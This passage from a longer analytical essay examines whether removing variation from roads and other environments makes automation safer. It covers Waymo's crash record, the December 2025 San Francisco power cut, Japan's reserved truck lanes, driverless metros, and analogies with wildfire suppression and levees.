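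Pedestrians would also need time to cross, and Dresner and Stone suggested push-button signals for this. The results for fully automated traffic therefore apply better to a motorway interchange than to a high street, even one with no human drivers.

VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone acknowledged in *Replacing the Stop Sign* (2008) that the infrastructure was too expensive for some junctions, and proposed a version without a manager. Researchers have continued to develop the managed version, but often for a fully automated fleet, which does not exist. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024), for example, still assumes that every vehicle is automated and can communicate with the junction.

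### The argument for a ban

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argued on moral grounds for excluding human drivers. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to endanger others who have not consented. The public accepts the danger of driving because people need to travel, but objects when a driver adds to it needlessly, for example by drinking. Once a driverless car endangers third parties less than a human driver does, anyone who chooses to drive adds needless risk. Sparrow and Howard concluded that human driving should then become illegal, as drunk driving is.

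They expected courts and insurers to discourage human driving too. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver for switching off a safer automated system, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. They didn't expect an immediate ban, because people keep their cars for about a decade and some love driving. They thought a law requiring new cars to have no manual controls was more likely. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, defended a similar ban on making, selling and buying new human-driven cars, by analogy with compulsory vaccination.

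The comparison with drink-driving needs a threshold for how much extra risk is too much. Societies already permit risks they could easily avoid. Lower speed limits would save lives, as Sparrow and Howard admit, and so would devices that prevent cars from speeding. They reply that the public would see such a device as a loss and a driverless car as an improvement. That may be right as a political prediction, but it doesn't explain why it is wrong to drive a little more dangerously than a machine if it is permissible to drive a little faster than necessary.

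The gain also depends on which human drivers the automated car is safer than. A small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most deaths on the road. Suppose 100 drivers have 100 crashes in a decade, and ten of them account for 55. The other ninety have 45, or half a crash each. An automated car that averages 0.7 crashes over the same period would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than those ninety. Putting everyone in such cars would prevent 30 crashes overall but raise the number among the ninety careful drivers from 45 to 63.

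Sparrow and Howard note that an ethics based on duties to individuals might require the machine to be safer than most drivers, or even than the best one. They expect the choice of standard to matter only briefly, because they think engineers who can build a machine safer than the average driver will soon build one safer than the best.

Sparrow and Howard's last argument is that less variety on the road would make driverless cars much safer, because they would not have to predict human drivers, who might also learn to cut in front of cautious cars. This is plausible, but pedestrians can also learn to step in front of them, and Sparrow and Howard concede that removing human drivers would not solve that. They also concede that it would be hard to find out what a road with only driverless cars would be like. In 2017 they could not say how well driverless cars would do without a ban either, but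 there is now much better evidence on that.

### Driverless cars in ordinary traffic

Early automated cars had a poor safety record. Grabbe (2024), in *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, cites an analysis of Californian tests from 2014 to 2017, in which automated prototypes from twelve manufacturers, with safety drivers on board, had 42 accidents in about 1.1 million miles. The analysis concluded that the prototypes did 15 to 22 times worse per mile than human drivers.

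The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, has since compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in four cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, per mile, the taxis had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police.

Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are difficult to compare because companies have had to report very minor incidents to the federal regulator, while people report only some of their crashes. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads between 2021 and 2024, and kept the 22 per cent that a human driver would probably have reported. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles of driving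 with no one at the wheel. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The sample has only 64 crashes, so allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human rate of 4.06. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to include creates more doubt. But even if they wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they included, the corrected rate would be 2.56, 37 per cent below the human rate.

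Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied between cities. Its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. San Francisco's result might mean that crowded, varied streets are harder for Waymo's cars, but four cities are too few to tell, and human crash rates also differ from place to place.

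Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. They cover 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, including 93 per cent fewer that injure pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injure cyclists.

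At junctions, Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, or 390 fewer, which implies about 16 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 406. This is one of its largest reported advantages, even though the number of possible situations should make a junction in mixed traffic one of the hardest places for a machine. This is probably because a car that watches in every direction and gives way readily doesn't need a separate plan for each of the 160,000 situations. People also do badly at junctions, where between 25 and 45 per cent of all collisions happen, according to Dresner and Stone.

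Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police reports and local mileage, and applies a 32 per cent correction for injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be about three-quarters. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Fatal crashes are too rare for the figures to show yet whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

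Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a more serious objection from some critics, that Waymo is comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. If so, governments could get part of the benefit by requiring it in cars that people drive. The article also reports a warning from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that overall safety figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

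### What a ban would add

A ban on human driving would replace human drivers with machines and simplify the roads on which the machines drive. Waymo's record helps to separate these two effects, because its cars already drive themselves on roads they share with human drivers.

By the IIHS rates, replacing the human driver reduced crashes from 4.06 to 1.28 per million miles, a reduction of 2.78. Removing all the other human drivers nearby could prevent at most the remaining 1.28. So at least two-thirds of the possible reduction came without restricting the road to automated vehicles.

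The remaining third may still be worth having, and human drivers probably cause much of it. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the main contributor to their crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. Many of these crashes would disappear if the car behind were automated too. That would happen gradually as more people switched, even without a ban.

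A ban might also be an inefficient way to get people to switch. In the example of the hundred drivers, suppose an automated car has 68 per cent fewer crashes than the average driver, or 0.32 each. If everyone switches, crashes fall from 100 to 32. If only the ten most dangerous drivers switch, crashes fall to about 48, which is about three-quarters of the possible reduction. Courts could achieve much of this by taking away dangerous drivers' licences and leaving them to use driverless taxis, without banning anyone else. But the three-quarters figure depends on numbers invented for the example, and courts can't always identify dangerous drivers in advance.

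Progress has therefore weakened the safety case for excluding human drivers, at least for taxis like Waymo's in cities like Phoenix, but not the capacity case. Crash records are no evidence that a junction can handle three times the traffic while a twentieth of the drivers are human, and Waymo's cars still wait at red lights. The safety record also depends on Waymo choosing where its cars operate. A ban on human drivers would put automated vehicles on every road where people drive now, including many where nobody has tested them.

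### Japan's reserved lanes

Waymo's taxis have shown that Level 4 driving does not require automating all traffic participants or building a control system underneath them. Some engineers still think Level 5 requires both. In *Autonomous trucking shifts into gear in Japan*, published in Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' MHI Spectra, the manager Tadayoshi Mannami says this of "truly autonomous" driving, by which he means Level 5. His company has an interest in infrastructure.

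Japan has gone further than most countries in reserving road space for automated lorries, partly because it is short of drivers. *Dedicated self driving truck lane to open in Japan* (Jen, 2024) describes a government plan to reserve a lane of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between the Tokyo area and Nagoya, for these lorries overnight. *Tier IV successfully tests autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes* (Awan, 2025) reports that the software company Tier IV had completed test runs there by May 2025.

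The choice of night-time matters because a reserved lane takes space from other drivers. Suppose 1,800 vehicles an hour use three lanes, 600 to a lane, and 5 per cent of them are automated. If the road authority reserves one lane for automated vehicles, that lane will carry 90 vehicles an hour and the other two will carry 855 each, an increase of over 40 per cent. The three lanes would carry equal traffic only if a third of the vehicles were automated. At night roads usually have spare capacity, so reserving a lane affects other drivers much less.

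Trials on the expressway continued in 2026. Prime Mover Magazine's *Long haul autonomous truck testing in Japan* describes one from 16 to 20 February, in which a lorry made two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka. On each 500-kilometre leg, it used automated driving for about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei, between two service areas in Shizuoka Prefecture. The team recorded how much the trailer swayed, how accurately the lorry kept to its lane and how long it drove hands-off. The system was only Level 2+, and EVMagz reports that a driver stayed in the cab to monitor it and intervene. EVMagz also reports a second trial, in which a group of companies led by Toyota Tsusho ran a Level 2 lorry on the Shin-Tomei and Tomei expressways from 13 February to 12 March.

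Measurements like these show how well a lorry drives, but not how much a reserved lane helps. To measure the lane's effect, the operators would have to run the same lorry in an ordinary lane at the same time of night and count how often the driver had to step in. A reserved lane also doesn't relieve the driver shortage as long as each lorry still carries a driver.

Commercial operators have meanwhile used automated driving over much more than 100 kilometres. ChemXplore's *Toray and T2 commercialize autonomous petrochemical trucking* describes Level 2 lorries that carry plastic resin from Chiba to Osaka and use automated driving for about 440 of the 520 kilometres. Automated lorries can evidently use long stretches of expressway when a person is ready to take over. A reserved lane would be worthwhile if it let companies remove the driver sooner than they could in ordinary traffic, which these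 supervised trials cannot show.

Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) has a more radical plan for an "Autoflow Road" between Tokyo and Osaka, reserved for unmanned vehicles carrying goods. The ministry would also standardise loads to fit one size of pallet and use the road as a moving warehouse to even out demand. It hopes to open the first sections by 2030, possibly along parts of the Shin-Tomei still under construction.

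Building a new road avoids taking a lane from existing drivers, but it costs money. The ministry expects the road to cover between 8 and 22 per cent of the future shortfall in freight capacity. Even if it works as planned, Japan will have to find at least 78 per cent of the missing capacity elsewhere, and any lorries that provide it on ordinary roads will still share those roads with human drivers.

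## What happens when excluded variation returns?

Fallen trees, lost motorists and ice can still appear on a road reserved for unmanned lorries. Operators of a simplified environment therefore need a correct description of the permitted conditions, a way to detect departures from them, and a safe response when these occur.

An automated lorry might be designed for wet and dry roads but not for ice. Its makers describe the permitted conditions as any night with an air temperature above 0 °C. The lorry has a thermometer and pulls into the next service area when the reading falls to zero. The description is wrong if a bridge can freeze while the air is at 2 °C. Detection fails if the thermometer sits too close to the warm engine. The response fails if the service area is already full of lorries that stopped for the same reason.

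If each part works 19 times in 20, independently of the others, all three will work about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), and about one breach in seven will get no safe response. But failures are often linked. An ice storm that blocks the road may also bring down the radio mast that carries the lorry's calls for help.

### Describing what can happen

Safety engineers address this problem with ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in a vehicle has broken. It uses the term "triggering condition" for a situation that exposes a weakness in the design, such as low sun that dazzles a camera. Developers look for as many of these conditions as they can, then either redesign the vehicle to handle each one or reduce variety by restricting where and when it operates. They must also argue that the conditions they have not found are sufficiently unlikely.

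Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that the standard doesn't help developers decide how many unknown conditions are acceptable. They think some will inevitably remain in a complex system, especially those that involve several things happening together. They also describe a kind of uncertainty in which a model omits something relevant and nothing inside the model reveals the omission. The lorry's thermometer readings can't show that air temperature is the wrong thing to measure, so somebody outside the system has to notice a lorry skidding at 2 °C.

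Rare conditions take many tests to find. If a condition arises on one journey in a million, a million test journeys have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and three million have a 5 per cent chance. Describing the operating domain in more detail also requires more tests, because icy bridges and icy roads, for example, may each need their own. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) write in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that researchers have not yet settled how detailed the description must be, and that a cautious approach would require an impractical number of test samples.

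Burton and McDermid conclude that engineers need to build in resilience as well as robustness. A developer can reduce the number of unknown conditions by restricting the vehicle to fewer places, but still needs a response that works for conditions nobody anticipated.

### Driverless metros

Metros come closest to meeting all three requirements. Lille has run trains without drivers since 1983. A typical driverless line runs through tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many lines have platform doors that open only when a train is in position. The description of the permitted set can therefore be short. It has to cover other trains, faults, smoke and passengers caught in doors, but not cyclists or oncoming lorries. The signalling system follows every train's position, and staff in a control room watch the line.

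When something goes wrong, a train usually stops, which is safe because the signalling also holds back the train behind. Stopping is less safe if the train is on fire in a tunnel, so operators generally try to get it to a station first.

The evidence that the physical barrier works is strong. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides in South Korea* (Chung et al., 2016) estimated that the doors reduced suicides at stations by 89 per cent, with a plausible range from 57 to 97 per cent. The doors work whether or not the train has a driver, so the result supports separating people from the track rather than automating the trains.

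Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, found that lines without staff on their trains could operate with 30 to 70 per cent fewer employees. The evidence on reliability was more limited, but it suggested that these lines were also more reliable. However, many driverless lines are newer than the lines with drivers, and new trains and signals would probably have made them more reliable anyway.

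Two accidents happened inside an intact boundary. In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen, because a broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A fence keeps out external disturbances, but the description of the system must also include the ways the machine itself can fail.

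Separation is expensive, particularly on an old line. A 2022 study for New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority found that only 128 of the subway's 472 stations could take platform doors. Many of the other platforms were too narrow or too weak. Fitting doors at the 128 stations would cost about $7 billion, or roughly $55 million a station, before any spending on driverless trains. Cohen and colleagues also found that driverless lines cost more to build.

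Driverless trains are much harder to run on a line without a fence. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a German project to prepare the safety case for a driverless regional train on an open line. The train's software has to pick out the rails in a camera image. Fog and heavy rain, which generally don't matter for a vehicle confined to a factory building, affect how safely the train can run.

### The San Francisco power cut

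On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic lanes and junctions. The cars were programmed to treat dark lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and it would wait for the answer.

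Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above usual, the assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

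The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, almost two per car. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car needs outside help to proceed, but Waymo warned that the total also included cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

Waymo's description of a dark junction was therefore mostly adequate, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of cars reaching dark junctions on the same evening and asking the same assistants for help. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

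Some invented numbers show how quickly a shared team of assistants can fall behind. Suppose 800 cars depend on assistants who can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car drives for an hour between requests, about 13 requests arrive each minute and the assistants keep up. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every 10 minutes of driving. Let W be the average wait in minutes. Each car then makes one request every 10 + W minutes, and the team can answer only 20 a minute, so

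800 / (10 + W) = 20,

which gives W = 30. Each car drives for 10 minutes and stands still for 30, so at any moment 600 of the 800 cars are waiting. There would be hardly any queue if the cars drove for more than 40 minutes between requests, and the wait would grow quickly below that. This resembles what happened in San Francisco, where the fleet ran for hours without much trouble and then had to shut down within about an hour of the surge.

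A power cut is a large-scale disturbance in Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's sense because it affects many vehicles at once. Human drivers who hesitate at a dark traffic light can still decide for themselves when to go. Waymo's cars all followed the same rule for when to ask for help and relied on the same people to answer, so each request lengthened the wait for the other cars.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith speculated that poor management of the queue of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone. He also speculated that cars might have lost their wireless connections, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported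 that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog of requests, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed.

The third requirement, a safe response, was the least well met. A metro train can stop and wait because nothing else can enter its section of track, but a car that waits in a junction becomes a disturbance for everyone else. Smith wants the SAE scale to set a minimum standard for the condition in which an automated vehicle may come to rest. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, it should arguably count as Level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4.

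### What the stopped cars cost the city

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the emergency services' account. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

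One ambulance set out at 5.14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff first rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5.28, and rang again at 5.55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold.

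The city and the company disagree about some of the damage. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, at a hearing in January. Waymo's later filing mentioned two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four. SFMTA believes its counts are too low, because staff had more urgent work than recording incidents. It also admits that the records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. With traffic lights out and emergency calls up 40 per cent, some delays would have happened without robotaxis.

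Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A company can stop taking passengers immediately, but getting hundreds of cars off jammed streets takes longer.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company said that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, when it had worked during smaller power cuts, and that it was adapting the rule to its current scale.

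These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in an earthquake that blocked roads and cut off communications while the traffic lights stayed on. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and to have companies rehearse them with the city. Such plans are more useful against an unknown cause because they prepare for the result, a few hundred stationary cars.

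Three months later, on the evening of 31 March 2026, a similar failure with a different cause stopped more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody reported injuries, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

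### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers the recall of 3,791 vehicles that followed.

Waymo did not yet have a permanent repair, so it reduced the range of conditions its cars could drive in. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This was quick and did not require the cars to get better at judging water, but the company now had to know where floods were likely before its cars arrived.

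A month later, on 20 May, a sudden downpour flooded parts of Atlanta. An empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued a warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), one rider's Waymo got stuck in water three times, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out twice. At the third flood, under a bridge, the car took the deeper lane while other traffic was moving more easily through the shallower one.

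The weather alerts detect floods only indirectly. They are useful when heavy rain is forecast, but Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main. Narrowing the permitted driving conditions on paper left the cars exposed whenever the forecast came late. The case doesn't show that Waymo's cars handled the storm worse than human drivers did, because people misjudged the Atlanta flood too, and the water completely submerged several ordinary vehicles.

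Lane closures caused similar trouble. In July, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. Sometimes they failed to recognise the zone (a failure of detection), and sometimes they gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard (a failure of response). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November after cars had entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

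### People who rarely practise

When a boundary fails, a person often has to take over, as the agent did in Atlanta by reversing the car out of the water. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that person may be badly prepared. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't.

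Skills fade without use, so an expert operator may become clumsy after years of monitoring an automated system. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. Operators also know the process less well, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by controlling it. They cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and an operator who steps in suddenly may need time to work out the system's state. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

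Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

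The test supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. Hand skills lasted better than she feared, at least among pilots who had learned to fly before relying on automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the thinking tasks. Mind-wandering may have eroded their skills, but weaker pilots may also be more prone to it. The test involved only sixteen pilots in a simulator, so it can't establish how common such problems are on real flights.

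Bainbridge's argument also explains little of what went wrong in San Francisco, where Waymo had too few assistants for the number of requests. The assistants answered requests every day, so they had plenty of practice at confirming that a car could go. The argument applies better to the managers who had to decide when to withdraw the fleet, because they would seldom have had to make that decision. An operator can give such managers practice through drills, but it has to pay for them every year, even when nothing happens.

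### When the narrow system is cheaper

Suppose a company can choose between a narrow system, which works only inside its permitted set, and a broad one, which can handle much of what lies outside. The narrow system costs a = 1 million a year to run and loses Ln = 10 million in each breach. The broad one costs b = 5 million a year and loses Lb = 2 million in the same event. With n breaches a year, the expected annual costs are a + nLn and b + nLb. They are equal when

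n = (b − a) / (Ln − Lb) = 4 / 8 = 0.5.

The narrow system is cheaper if breaches happen less often than once every two years. With one breach every five years, the narrow system costs an average of 3 million a year and the broad system costs 5.4 million. With one breach every year, the narrow system costs 11 million a year and the broad system costs 7 million.

The loss per breach tends to grow as people come to depend on a service. In a taxi service's first year, passengers whose taxi doesn't come can drive or call another firm. A few years later, some have sold their cars and the other firm may have closed. The next table shows the results if Ln grows by 20 per cent a year while the other three numbers stay the same.

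| Years since launch | Ln (millions) | Break-even breaches a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 0.21 |

If a breach happens on average once every four years (n = 0.25), the narrow system is the right choice at launch but the wrong one by the fourth year, even though breaches are no more frequent and the system works as well as before. This reversal happens more slowly if Lb grows too. If both losses double, the break-even rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Growth in the size of the service need not by itself change the choice, because the break-even rate stays at 0.5 if the running costs and the losses all double.

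The company could also keep the narrow system and improve its response to breaches. If an alert and regular drills cost 0.2 million a year and reduce Ln from 10 million to 6 million, the break-even rate rises to 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. Waymo's new alert is an investment of this kind, though Waymo has not published figures showing how much the alert saves.

The breach rate, n, is the hardest number to estimate because a company with a good boundary sees few breaches. If breaches occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in t years is e^(−nt). At the original break-even rate of 0.5, the chance of three years without a breach is 22 per cent, so a company could easily have three clean years with a system that was no cheaper than the alternative. The chance of six clean years is only 5 per cent, so six are better evidence that the breach rate is below break-even. But if Ln has been growing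 by 20 per cent a year, the break-even rate has by then fallen to 0.14. At that rate, the chance of six clean years is 42 per cent, and the company would need about 21 clean years for the chance to fall to 5 per cent.

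## Does suppressing small disturbances make large ones worse?

The loss from a breach can grow just because people come to rely on a service. Holling and Meffe make a stronger claim in their account of collapsing forests and fisheries, that suppressing small disturbances makes the remaining large ones worse. "Worse" could mean that the average event is more severe, that the largest event does more damage, or that total losses over a century are higher. Suppression can have one of these effects without the others. For example, preventing nine in ten small accidents will make the average accident more serious even if it has no effect on the big ones.

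### Wildfire

Putting out fires lets fuel build up. Suppose fallen needles and branches add one unit of fuel a year to a pine forest, each fire burns everything on the ground, and mature trees survive any fire of up to 20 units. If a fire comes every ten years, it burns ten units and the mature trees survive. If crews put out every fire for 50 years and then fail to stop one, it burns 50 units and kills them, although the total fuel burned over the 50 years is the same. This harm occurs only if fuel keeps accumulating. In a damp forest where rot keeps fuel from exceeding 15 units, a fire after 50 years would burn only 15, and the mature trees would survive.

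Firefighting also changes which fires escape. Crews can usually stop a slow fire in damp undergrowth, but not one spreading through treetops in a hot wind. Suppose a region has 90 mild fires and 10 severe ones a year, and crews stop 80 of the mild ones and two of the severe ones. Severe fires then make up 8 of the remaining 18, so their share rises from 10 to 44 per cent even though there are fewer of them. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) calls this the suppression bias. It begins as soon as crews start fighting fires, whereas fuel takes years to build up.

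Kreider and colleagues simulated the bias because they could not measure it directly. Firefighters work almost everywhere, even in remote wilderness, which leaves little land without suppression for comparison. The researchers' model starts each fire on a random day of a 150-day season and gives it daily wind and moisture. Crews arrive after one, two or four hours, depending on the policy, and are less likely to stop a fire that is already large or intense. If the fire escapes, further crews slow its daily spread, greatly where it burns gently but hardly at all where it burns fiercely. The researchers then ran the same fire with the same weather and fuel but no firefighting, so any difference came from suppression.

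With the most aggressive policy, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no firefighting. Mean severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3.

To compare this with climate change, the researchers held fuel constant and made the air steadily drier. Without firefighting, mean severity took 102 years of drying to rise by the same amount. In separate runs with constant dryness and increasing fuel, firefighting raised mean severity by 0.22, which was also equivalent to 102 years of fuel build-up. The climate figure assumes a high-emissions scenario, and would double to about 204 years if the air dried half as fast.

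In this model, crews can only shorten the distance a fire spreads, and one year's fires have no effect on the next year's fuel. Suppression therefore raised average severity by removing mild burning, without making any fire burn more intensely. The model can't be used to test whether fuel build-up makes the largest fires larger, a claim Holling's argument depends on. Kreider and colleagues suggest that including fuel build-up would widen the difference, and that their estimate may be conservative.

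As the air dried, the area burned also grew faster with firefighting, by 5.0 per cent a year under the most aggressive policy compared with 1.8 per cent without firefighting, but it started from a smaller area. Suppose firefighting at first reduces the area burned each year from 100 square kilometres to 5. After 50 years, these rates would give about 57 square kilometres with firefighting and 244 without. The region with firefighters would still lose much less land, but its annual burned area would have grown elevenfold, and its residents might be less prepared.

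*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* simulates a Mediterranean landscape and gives a more favourable picture of suppression. Strong active firefighting reduced the total area burned by up to about 89 per cent, with little variation between climate scenarios, and large fires accounted for less of the burned area than they did without firefighting. A weaker, opportunistic strategy reduced the total by only about 9 per cent in the baseline climate. Without firefighting, climate change increased the area burned by up to 64 per cent. If crews could be as effective as they are in the strongest strategy, firefighting would more than offset the effect of climate change on the area burned.

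The results of both simulations depend heavily on how well crews are assumed to fight intense fires. Kreider and colleagues assume that firefighting becomes almost useless above a certain intensity. In their simulation, the largest 1 per cent of fires caused 91 per cent of the burned area under the most aggressive policy, compared with 4 per cent when nobody fought the fires. The figure in American records is 98 per cent. This similarity supports their assumption, though other processes can also concentrate the damage in a few fires.

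Field evidence is consistent with this. Kreider and colleagues cite studies that found fires were less severe and had more varied effects in protected areas, where firefighters tend to intervene less. But protected areas may also differ in altitude, rainfall or past logging, any of which could affect how severely they burn.

Crews could reduce the bias by letting mild fires burn and concentrating on intense ones that they can still control. When Kreider and colleagues simulated this policy, the share burned at high severity was about 17 per cent lower than with no firefighting, averaged over the range of dryness. The policy would bring more frequent light smoke, and it isn't safe everywhere. As summers get hotter and people build more houses in forests, managers will be able to let fires burn in fewer places and on fewer days.

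### Floods and levees

A levee, or flood embankment, can make a later flood more damaging by encouraging people to build on the land it protects. The geographer Gilbert White described this "levee effect" in the 1940s. The levee doesn't store up water for a later flood in the way that an unburned forest stores fuel for a later fire.

Take a floodplain with 100 houses. Each year there is a 1 in 10 chance of a small flood, which does $20,000 of damage to each house, and a 1 in 100 chance of a large one, which does $100,000. The expected loss is

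0.1 × 100 × $20,000 + 0.01 × 100 × $100,000 = $300,000 a year.

Suppose 100 houses by a river have an expected flood loss of $300,000 a year, and a levee that stops only the small floods reduces this to $100,000. If people then build another 100 houses, the large flood will cost $20 million instead of $10 million, but the expected loss will be $200,000 a year, still below its original level. It returns to $300,000 only when there are 300 houses. So evidence that people build behind levees shows that a rare disaster will be bigger, but not that the levee increased losses overall. The calculation leaves out the cost of the levee and the value of living by the river.

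Ding, Lin and colleagues, in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, used about 70 years of land-cover maps to compare urban growth before and after the construction of thousands of levee systems in the contiguous United States. After construction, urban growth sped up by 62 per cent on the protected floodplains and by 29 per cent in the surrounding counties. If growth on the floodplains would otherwise have sped up as much as it did in their counties, the levees made it about 26 per cent faster (1.62 / 1.29 = 1.26).

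The comparison with counties removes some of the effect of general prosperity, but a floodplain may have been the most promising place in its county to build. Officials may also have built levees where they expected growth. The economists Kydland and Prescott argued in 1977 that people will build on a floodplain if they expect the government to protect them once they are there, in which case the government builds the levee because of the houses.

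*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* describes counties where growth slowed after a levee went up. The paper measures urban growth but acknowledges that a better definition of the levee effect would include the resulting flood risk.

Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened over time and then reversed from the late 1970s. They attribute this to laws that restricted building on floodplains. Another possible explanation is that later levees protected land with less room for growth, since some floodplains in the study were already fully built up before their levees were built. If the laws were responsible, governments can prevent the levee effect through policy.

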